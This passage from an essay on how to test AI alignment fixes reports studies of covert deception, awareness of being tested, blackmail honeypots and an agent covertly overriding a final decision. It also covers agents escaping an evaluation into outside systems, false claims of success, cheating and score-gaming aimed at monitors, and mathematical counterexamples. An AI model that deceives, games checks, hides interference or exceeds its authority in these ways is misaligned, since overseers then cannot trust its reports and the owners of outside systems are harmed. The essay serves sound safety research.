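The rate of covert actions fell from 13% to 0.4% for o3 and from 8.7% to 0.3% for o4-mini. This is strong evidence that the training affected behavior beyond the cases it used, although rare but serious failures remained. The improvement was smaller on conversations that resemble real use of ChatGPT, where deception, such as falsely claiming to have fixed a user's code, fell from 31.4% to 14.2%. OpenAI warns that the two measurements use different methods and says it doesn't fully understand the gap.

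After the training, the models more often recognised that they were being tested, which may explain part of the improvement. To find out whether this affected their behaviour, the researchers edited the reasoning that the models write before acting. Removing remarks about being tested made covert actions more common, and adding such remarks made them less common. Some of the improvement may therefore disappear in real use.

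A model that recognises tests could act covertly much more often in use than in tests. Suppose it recognises 90% of tests and never acts covertly in those, but acts covertly 4% of the time when it sees no sign of a test. Its measured rate would be 0.4%, the same as o3's after training. If it never mistook real work for a test, its rate in use would be 4%, ten times as high.

Evaluation awareness also rose during ordinary training to make the models more capable, so the problem is likely to grow. The researchers could detect it only by reading the models' reasoning. OpenAI cautions that this method works only if developers don't train the models to make that reasoning look good.

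### Near-copies of the test or reasons for the behaviour?

The best evidence about which repairs transfer comes from Anthropic. In 2025, its researchers reported that models from several companies sometimes took harmful actions in fictional dilemmas, such as blackmailing an engineer to avoid being shut down. In *Teaching Claude Why*, Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues (2026) compared ways to repair this behavior in Claude Sonnet 4. They measured the average failure rate on three "honeypots", scenarios that tempt a model to blackmail someone, sabotage research or frame someone for a crime.

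| Training data | Amount of text (tokens) | Failure rate on the honeypots |
|---|---|---|
| None added | – | 22% |
| Similar dilemmas in which the AI behaves well | 30 million | 15% |
| Similar dilemmas in which it also reasons about its values | 29 million | 3% |
| More of the same | 85 million | 1% |
| Advice to users who face dilemmas themselves | 3 million | 1% |

Training on near-copies of the honeypots could almost eliminate failures on the honeypots themselves, but it didn't reduce misalignment on separate automated audits. Kutasov and colleagues consider such training risky because it makes misalignment harder to detect without removing much of it. Training on the advice data worked as well on the honeypots with about 1/28 as much text, and it produced the best overall result on a broader audit.

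The advice data was unlike the test, but it substantially reduced failures only after Claude rewrote each answer to fit Anthropic's constitution, a document describing the values the company wants Claude to have. Without that final step, the failure rate was 19%, hardly better than with no added data. The researchers concluded that teaching a model the reasons for good behaviour works better than only showing it good behaviour.

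Another Anthropic experiment helps to explain why. Researchers first trained each model on documents that gave different reasons for the same cheese preferences, then trained all the models on identical examples of those preferences. The models then expressed different values on subjects such as art and transport, each in line with the reasons it had learned. Many general rules can fit the same examples, just as 27 sign functions remained possible after two tests, and here the earlier training influenced which rule each model adopted.

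Teaching models the reasons for good behavior has limits. Kutasov and colleagues also trained models on documents about the constitution and stories about admirable AI systems, which reduced the blackmail rate from 65% to 19% in one experiment. But they don't claim that their methods would stop a model from learning to exploit flaws in its training rewards, known as reward hacking. *Shallow Beliefs* (2026) found that training on synthetic documents did not protect models from the wider misalignment that reward hacking can cause.

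Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026), in *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures*, tested whether repairs for ten kinds of failure, including deception and giving in to a user's false beliefs, carried over to a benchmark not used to develop them. AI agents devised the repairs for small open models, using three to five public benchmarks for each failure, while the researchers kept an additional benchmark hidden. For all ten failures, the highest-scoring repair outperformed the untrained model on the hidden benchmark. Repairs optimised for only one benchmark did not generalise. The failures were well known and already had tests, and the researchers didn't check whether the repairs would survive extensive later training on other tasks.

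### Searching again after the repair

A repair may also look better than it is because researchers keep testing for the same kinds of failure. After Anthropic reported substantial progress on the blackmail tests, Lynch, Hughes and colleagues (2026), in *Agentic Misalignment in Summer 2026*, looked for other kinds. In simulated settings, they found models covertly changing code, helping users commit fraud, mislabelling transcripts and coaching people to disclose confidential information.

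In one scenario, an AI agent objects to an experiment it is working on, and the project leader tells it that the decision is final. The researchers ran this scenario 20 times with each of 12 models. Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro interfered without permission in 19 runs and hid what it had done in 11 of them. Ten of the other models never interfered covertly, but many did so openly. Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6, for example, blocked or changed the experiment in 13 runs and told the team each time. People can correct interference they are told about, but the agent has still overridden their decision.

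The new search found other kinds of failure in models that had done well on the blackmail tests. The figures don't show how well the blackmail repair transferred, because nobody tested the same models on this scenario without the repair. They also can't be used to rank the models. The researchers developed the scenario mainly against Gemini 3.1 Pro and Claude Opus 4.5, so a different version might have exposed other models, and 20 runs without covert interference are consistent with a true rate of up to about 14%.

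### When testing leads a developer to reject a model

In September 2026, OpenAI decided not to release GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned to launch in October. *OpenAI shelves next-gen GPT-6.1 Astra model release over safety concerns* (Rai, 2026) reports that the model was more deceptive than its predecessor in internal tests. It sometimes gave inaccurate accounts of what it had done, and it went beyond the tasks users had authorised without asking them. Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, said the model "didn't quite meet the bar" on either point.

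OpenAI could reject the model after finding failures it considered serious enough, without having to rule out others. The decision shows that a developer can act on a counterexample even when a launch is weeks away. But OpenAI ran the tests and set the standard itself, so we can learn little from this case about what a company less willing to delay would do.

The failure may also be connected to an improvement. According to Digital Trends' *OpenAI pulls the plug on GPT-6.1 Astra launch*, the model had become less likely to stop before finishing a task. Jain described how hard it is to train an agent to push through obstacles while staying within its permitted scope. A repair that rewards stopping to ask could make the model more likely to leave tasks unfinished again, so OpenAI would need to test for both problems.

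Engadget's *OpenAI reportedly cancels GPT-6.1 Astra's release over deceptive behavior* reports that OpenAI planned to look for the cause of the behaviour and continue training the same base model with rewards for correct behaviour. In November it released GPT-6.2 Astra, according to Bloomberg's *OpenAI Unveils New Astra AI Model After Scrapping Prior Release* (2026). If OpenAI trained the new model on the rejected one's failures, the best evidence that this fixed the problem would come from unfamiliar tasks where the new model could gain by exceeding its authority or misreporting its work.

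### The search itself can do harm

When CEGIS tests a program on a bad input, a failure usually wastes only some computing time. An AI agent can cause real damage during a test if it reaches systems outside the test environment. In 2026, OpenAI's agents escaped a cybersecurity evaluation and broke into Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models. According to Engadget, OpenAI disclosed other incidents, including ones where agents broke into Australia's public health insurance system and a German coding forum. Bloomberg reports that OpenAI and Anthropic have each described incidents in which test versions of their models accessed outside platforms.

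The people who run those systems hadn't agreed to be part of a test. Developers therefore have to consider what harm a failure could cause before they try to produce one, especially when they remove safeguards to see what a model is capable of. Stronger isolation reduces the danger, and OpenAI cut off its most capable models' internet access before it resumed training them. But a test without a normal internet connection is less realistic, so the agent may recognise it more easily and the result may be less informative about real use.

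### Which tests can show a real repair?

To tell a real repair from one that only fits the tests, developers need failures that played no part in the training. Different wording is not enough, since a new blackmail scenario may still be a near-copy of the old ones. *Not All Misalignment Is Alike* (2026) uses a more systematic rule to study emergent misalignment. It assigns every test item to one of 15 subjects and removes those that match the subject of the training data:

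E(b, D) = all test items x for behaviour b where subject(x) ≠ subject(D).

If the training data consists of insecure code, for example, responses to malware requests don't count as evidence that misalignment has spread, because they are too close to what the model was trained on. Developers could test repairs the same way, by retraining on failures in one subject and measuring failures in others.

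Developers should still test the subject they trained on, because retraining can make behaviour there worse. *Aligned Data Can Induce Misalignment via Context Confusion* (2026) found that training on examples of good behaviour sometimes increased bad behaviour in the same area. After training on good privacy examples, one small Llama model gave misaligned responses on 31.2% of privacy tests. Broad alignment benchmarks showed no considerable increase in misalignment across the experiments, so a developer who used only those benchmarks could have missed the problem.

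A held-out test, like the stored tests in CEGIS, provides weaker evidence once developers have used it to choose a repair. Chen and colleagues used their hidden benchmark to choose among the leading repairs, then tested the chosen ones with automated audits they had not used for selection. The repairs outperformed the untrained models in almost all of those audits too. Developers who change a repair after a bad audit need new failures for the next check.

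Those fresh failures should come from searchers with different methods and assumptions, like the Redwood researchers who found what their contractors had missed. A separate AI auditor helps less if it also judges the results. In *Shallow Beliefs*, Claude Sonnet 4.6 both created the audit scenarios and scored the responses, so it could overlook the same kind of failure twice.

With these precautions, a fall in the failure rate is good evidence that a repair works beyond its training examples. The 3/n bound can then put an upper limit on the failure rate in situations like those in the test, provided the model behaves the same way when it suspects a test. The Apollo and OpenAI study used held-out environments built by different people, but its researchers couldn't tell how much of the improvement depended on the models recognising the environments as tests.

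## Can AI systems search for the counterexamples?

Testing a repair properly requires a steady supply of new failures, and people find them slowly, as Redwood's contractors did. An AI system can search faster and for longer, and people don't have to trust its judgement if they can check each failure it finds. The clearest examples of how well this can work come from mathematics.

### A refutation short enough to check by hand

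A polynomial map takes a point such as (x, y, z) and calculates a new point from it using only addition, subtraction and multiplication. If the map's Jacobian determinant, a number calculated from its rates of change, isn't zero at a point, the map has an inverse close to that point. The Jacobian conjecture, which Ott-Heinrich Keller proposed in 1939, is that if the determinant is the same non-zero number everywhere, another polynomial map reverses the whole map.

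In July 2026, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, announced a counterexample that he had found with the company's model Claude Fable 5. *On the Density of Polynomial Mappings Satisfying the Jacobian Conjecture* (2026) gives it in three lines:

```
f₁ = (1 + xy)³z + y²(1 + xy)(4 + 3xy)
f₂ = y + 3x(1 + xy)²z + 3xy²(4 + 3xy)
f₃ = 2x − 3x²y − x³z
```

The determinant of this map is −2 everywhere, so the map meets the conjecture's condition. But it sends three different points to the same place:

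| Point (x, y, z) | 1 + xy | 4 + 3xy | Result (f₁, f₂, f₃) |
|---|---|---|---|
| (0, 0, −1/4) | 1 | 4 | (−1/4, 0, 0) |
| (1, −3/2, 13/2) | −1/2 | −1/2 | (−1/4, 0, 0) |
| (−1, 3/2, 13/2) | −1/2 | −1/2 | (−1/4, 0, 0) |

The map has no inverse, because an inverse would have to send (−1/4, 0, 0) back to three points at once. Anyone can check the table with fractions. For the second point, f₁ is (−1/8)(13/2) + (9/4)(1/4) = −13/16 + 9/16 = −1/4. The determinant takes more algebra, but the calculation is routine and a computer can do it exactly. Terence Tao and Jared Duker Lichtman were among the mathematicians who reviewed and confirmed the counterexample, according to NDTV's *AI Cracks 87-Year-Old Math Mystery That Had Stumped Mathematicians Since 1939* (2026). None of these checks depends on how the model found the map.

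Finding the counterexample was much harder than checking it. It is easy to write down polynomial maps that have a constant determinant, or ones that merge points, but nobody had found a map that did both. SciTechDaily's *AI Helps Crack an 87-Year-Old Math Conjecture With One Tiny Formula* adds that several mathematicians had claimed to prove the conjecture, and that every proof contained a subtle error. *Goemans's Unsplittable-Flow Conjecture* (2026) describes the same imbalance in another refutation, a network with only seven vertices that came from ChatGPT. Checking the network starts with all its parts fixed, whereas searching for it means choosing the links, paths, demands and costs together.

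This advantage disappears when the search finds nothing, because other people then have nothing to check. For example, the Jacobian conjecture is still open for maps with two variables, and computations have confirmed it only for polynomials up to degree 100. In *Calabi-Yau at 50* (2026), a mathematician mentions spending a month on the two-variable case with chatbots, without finding a counterexample or a proof.

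An explicit counterexample can also be irrelevant to a conjecture, even if every step of the argument is correct, because it violates one of the conjecture's conditions. *GPT, the Counterexample Machine* (Sra, 2026) collects more than 15 counterexamples that Sra and others found with GPT Pro over 12 months. Sra accepts a refutation only if the statement was public before the search began, the counterexample satisfies every original condition, and other people can verify it independently. According to Sra, an AI system's claimed disproof of another well-known conjecture, Connes rigidity, is allegedly invalid because the system used a mathematical object that the conjecture excludes, which would violate the second rule.

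### What would someone have to check in a failure story?

A failure story about an alignment proposal is harder to check, because nobody can calculate whether the situation it describes could arise or whether the proposed training would produce the model in the story.

Failures of existing models are closer to the mathematical case. If a search turns up a prompt that leads a model to blackmail an engineer, other people can rerun the prompt and read the output. They can't do that with a story about the vault's predictor, because nobody has built the predictor.

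The philosopher Joe Carlsmith makes a similar distinction in his 2025 essay *Can we safely automate alignment research?* Experiments or formal methods can check the results of some alignment research. Other research is conceptual, and people evaluate it mainly by thinking about it, which he considers a comparatively weak test. He is more optimistic about automating the first kind, because people have a good record of evaluating ordinary science. He would then use large amounts of automated experimental work to learn which methods of evaluating AI research can be trusted, and apply those methods to the conceptual research.

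On this division, a prompt that makes a model misbehave belongs to experimental research, and most of ARC's counterexamples belong to conceptual research. Some of the conceptual counterexamples can be turned into experiments. Researchers could train small networks to see whether a human simulator is simpler to learn than a direct translator, and an AI agent could run many such experiments. Researchers could check the results, but someone would still have to decide what they imply about much larger networks.

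Decisions like that worry researchers at the UK's AI Security Institute. In *Automated alignment is harder than you think*, Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues (2026) argue that even experimental alignment research depends on tasks that have no clear criteria for success and on which human judgement is systematically flawed. Developers can't release a dangerous model to see whether it causes harm, so they study substitutes, such as honesty tests or small models deliberately trained to misbehave, and have to judge how much these reveal about the real system.

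Another such task is combining the results. Suppose ten experiments all suggest that a model is safe, and each would miss a dangerous model 20% of the time. If their errors are independent, the chance that all ten miss it is 0.2¹⁰, or about one in ten million. But suppose all ten rest on the same theory of how models behave, and none would detect the danger if that theory were false. If the theory has a 10% chance of being false, the chance of missing a dangerous model is at least 10%, even if every experiment was carried out perfectly. Such shared errors may be more common among agents that share weights and training data than among people.

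### A failure to inspect or a verdict to trust

These difficulties matter most when an AI system reports only its conclusion. A search tool returns a case, such as a map, a prompt or a story with its steps written out. The user has to understand the requirement well enough to recognise a violation, but doesn't need the skill to find one. If an agent returns only "safe" or "unsafe", the user has no case to inspect and has to judge the agent instead, by asking how it performed on problems with known answers, whether those problems resemble this one, and what its training rewarded.

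Carlsmith calls these two approaches output-focused and process-focused evaluation, and points out that people usually rely on both. Researchers often have good reason to believe that a colleague was trying to get the work right. They have less evidence of this kind about an AI system, so its work needs closer inspection.

The behavior of current models gives some reason to be cautious about their verdicts. Bowkis and colleagues cite tests in which GPT-5.5 falsely claimed success in 29% of samples on impossible coding tasks. Claude Opus 4.7 tried to cheat on such tasks 45% of the time by default.

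A person who reads the flaws an AI agent reports can correct only some of the agent's mistakes. Suppose an agent reviews 100 alignment proposals, of which 10 are sound. It approves all 10 and reports a flaw in 81 of the 90 unsound ones. A person can check those 81 reports and restore any proposal the agent rejected by mistake. But the agent also approves the other nine unsound proposals, and for these there is no reported flaw to check. They make up almost half of the 19 proposals it approves.

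As models improve, the skill that people need changes. A polynomial map is equally easy to check however capable the model that found it, but a more capable model can write longer failure stories that rely on less familiar ideas. At first, according to Bowkis and colleagues, people will choose the research targets and judge what the results mean while agents run experiments. Later, agents may propose their own measures of alignment and write the overall safety assessments, while people review completed projects, more as a funding body would. By then, knowing how to run an experiment matters less than recognising a bad argument in an unfamiliar form. Agents may also make mistakes that no human colleague would, such as naming a file "scheming_test.py", which reveals to the model that it is being tested.

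### How useful are critiques written by models?

Having models point out flaws is one way to keep people able to inspect AI work. In 2022, Saunders and colleagues at OpenAI trained language models to criticise summaries, and the critiques helped people find flaws they would otherwise have missed. The researchers' measurements also suggested that the models had relevant knowledge missing from their critiques. In 2024, OpenAI trained a model called CriticGPT to find errors in computer code. On code with naturally occurring errors, human judges preferred model-written critiques to human ones in 63% of cases. CriticGPT also reported bugs that didn't exist. People working with it caught about as many bugs as it did alone and reported fewer false ones.

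An invented flaw in a research argument takes more work to dismiss than an invented bug in code, which a programmer can often expose by running the program. *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) shows what model-written reviews of research are like. The researchers took the central questions of two unpublished submissions to NeurIPS, a leading AI conference. One was about the personas that language models adopt, and the other was about detecting when new data differs from the data a model was designed for. They gave each question to an agent running Claude Opus 4.8, with six days, $3,000 for model usage, and computing power for experiments. The original authors then graded the agents' papers as they would grade a conference submission.

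They gave one paper 2 out of 6 and the other 1 out of 6, both clear rejections. The agents had done all the engineering, including hundreds of experiments, and had started with ideas much like the authors' own. But they tested those ideas on small, artificial or hand-picked data and gave up on them too soon.

Each agent could also request a review from a second AI model that saw only the finished paper. This reviewer never recommended acceptance, and it raised many of the objections that the human experts later made. For example, both the human and the AI reviewer criticised the choice of personality traits in the first paper. The AI reviewer was less clear about which objections mattered most, since it listed the fatal ones among many minor ones. Its usual grade, "weak reject", was also milder than the experts' grades. A separate reviewing tool recommended accepting some early drafts, and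 both agents gave this too much weight.

Both papers were bad, so the study can't show whether the AI reviewer recognises good work. A reviewer that rejected everything would have reached the same verdicts. To measure how often the reviewer invents flaws, researchers would need to include papers that experts consider sound.

The agents also made little use of the objections they received. The reviewer often found a genuine fault in the candidate, but instead of choosing a much better one, the agent usually narrowed its claims and added caveats, a strategy Lakatos called exception-barring. Each agent had abandoned its most ambitious aims within ten hours, and neither started again with a new approach, although both finished with more than half of their $3,000 unspent.

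The study is early evidence because it covers only two papers. The graders knew that an AI had written them, and had already answered the questions in their own way. A second run on one question, using GPT-5.6 Sol and different software, had nearly all the same problems. Kirgis and colleagues couldn't test Anthropic's strongest model, and later models may do better. They disclose that some of the core team are known for doubting that AI will soon improve itself without limit. They have released the reviews and most of the logs so that others can judge.

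### Automated researchers with a score to improve

Chen and colleagues gave their agents a much clearer target. For each of the ten alignment failures in their study, five agents running Claude Opus 4.8 worked in parallel for up to 48 hours. Each agent proposed a training method, used it to train a small model for about half an hour, received scores on several benchmarks, and shared the result with the others before trying again.

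For comparison, 28 people with an average of 2.5 years in AI safety submitted 30 ideas for seven of the failures, with up to eight hours for each idea. The best agent method beat the best human idea on all seven, and took 6.4 hours on average to get ahead. On three of the seven, no human idea both improved the safety score and preserved the model's general abilities. An agent cost about $4 an hour to run, while the researchers were paid $150.

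The comparison favours the agents in two ways. The agents could see their scores and try again, while the people each submitted an idea without testing it. The agents' result was also the best of about 150 noisy scores. Even if all 150 methods were equally good, the highest score would be about 2.6 standard deviations too high on average, assuming independent measurement errors that follow a bell curve. For these reasons, Chen and colleagues don't treat the comparison as a direct contest. They conclude that agents can supply many promising methods for people to refine. The people in the study may also not have been the strongest in the field.

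Some agents took advantage of the noise. A monitoring model flagged cheating in 39 of 1,601 attempts (2.4%). In 26 of these, the agent resubmitted an unchanged method, hoping for a luckier score. Others built training data that imitated the benchmarks or tried to mislead the model that reviewed their plans. None of the methods reported for the failures was among those flagged. But a monitor can flag only the cheating it recognises, and Chen and colleagues warn that an agent more intent on high scores might hide it better.

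Chen and colleagues also started 30 runs from the human researchers' ideas, which made no difference to the results. This suggests that the agents needed little help choosing a method once they had a score to improve. But people had decided what to measure, and Chen and colleagues acknowledge that an agent would have nothing to work towards if a failure was too new or too rare to have a benchmark. Their study therefore supports automating the repair half of the loop for known failures, but provides little evidence that agents can find the first example of an unknown one.

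Kirgis and colleagues studied a different kind of work, in which part of the task was deciding what would count as a good answer. Their agents received criticism they could read, but had no score that reliably showed which changes were improvements. Developing a new alignment proposal is closer to this kind of work than to improving a benchmark score.

### What if most convincing proposals are wrong?

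Jan Leike, an alignment researcher, proposed in 2022 that people first build an AI system that can do alignment research as well as the best human experts, and then use it to solve the rest of the problem. He called this a minimal viable product for alignment. The plan is attractive if people can recognise a good alignment proposal more easily than they can write one. One participant in the discussion of his essay questioned this with a counting argument.

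Imagine every possible text that is 10,000 bits long. There are 2¹⁰⁰⁰⁰ of them. Suppose 2²⁰⁰ are alignment proposals that look right to a human reviewer, and 2¹⁰⁰ of those are right. If a system picks at random from the proposals that look right, the chance that its choice is right is

2¹⁰⁰ / 2²⁰⁰ = 2⁻¹⁰⁰,

or less than one in 10³⁰. Training the system to produce more convincing proposals doesn't help, because all 2²⁰⁰ are already convincing. Something else has to favour the correct ones by a factor of 2¹⁰⁰.

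The numbers are invented, and closer scrutiny of the proposals would change them. The participant later suggested that 2³⁰⁰ proposals might pass the quick checks used in training, 2²⁵⁰ might convince Paul Christiano for a day, and 2¹⁵⁰ might still convince him after five years. If the number of correct proposals stays at 2¹⁰⁰, the chance that one that still convinces him after five years is correct is 2⁻⁵⁰, or about one in a thousand trillion, which is vastly higher than before but still hopelessly low.

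The weakest assumption is that the system picks at random. Another participant replied that the same argument would apply to people. Most of the texts a human researcher could write to impress a colleague are also wrong, yet researchers sometimes write correct ones because they reason about the problem. Counting the convincing texts therefore doesn't show how often a particular author is right.

A third view in the discussion was that people have an advantage that AI systems may lack. An author can observe her own reasoning while she writes, and readers who know how she works can take that into account. An AI system may reach its answer quite differently from how it explains it. Bowkis and colleagues think training for approval makes this worse, because it removes the errors that reviewers notice and leaves the ones they don't. Such a system could do worse than an honest author who makes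 mistakes at random. How well the plan works depends mainly on what training has selected for, which the counting argument leaves out.

Leike doubted that unaided people would be able to reject every bad proposal. He relied instead on the weaker claim that people with AI assistance are better at evaluating proposals than at producing them. Reviewers can also be strict, because if they reject a good proposal, the system can use more computing power to produce another, whereas accepting a bad one may lead to disaster.

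An AI critic can supply part of the missing selection. If it exposes 99% of the wrong proposals that had convinced people and rejects none of the correct ones, it improves the odds by a factor of 100, or between 2⁶ and 2⁷. In the invented example, about 15 such critics would make a correct choice about as likely as not, provided that each caught 99% of the wrong proposals that the earlier ones missed. Fifteen copies of one model would fall far short, because they would tend to overlook the same flaws.

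The reply also depends on critics reporting flaws in a form that people can confirm. One participant argued that recognising an attack on a cipher is easier than inventing it, and that the same is true of arguments that a definition is inadequate. Another answered that cryptographers had probably spent far more effort learning to recognise a good cipher than designing one, and still can't prove that AES is secure. Both can be right, because confirming a particular flaw is easier than confirming that there are none.

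Researchers can measure how much a given critic helps. Bowkis and colleagues suggest using problems that experts can judge but non-experts can't, then checking against the experts' answers whether AI help improves the non-experts' judgements. They also suggest having one team instruct an agent to hide errors in a collection of research papers while another team tries to find them with AI help. But training that rewards whatever reviewers accept could leave errors that are harder to find than any the first team thought to hide.
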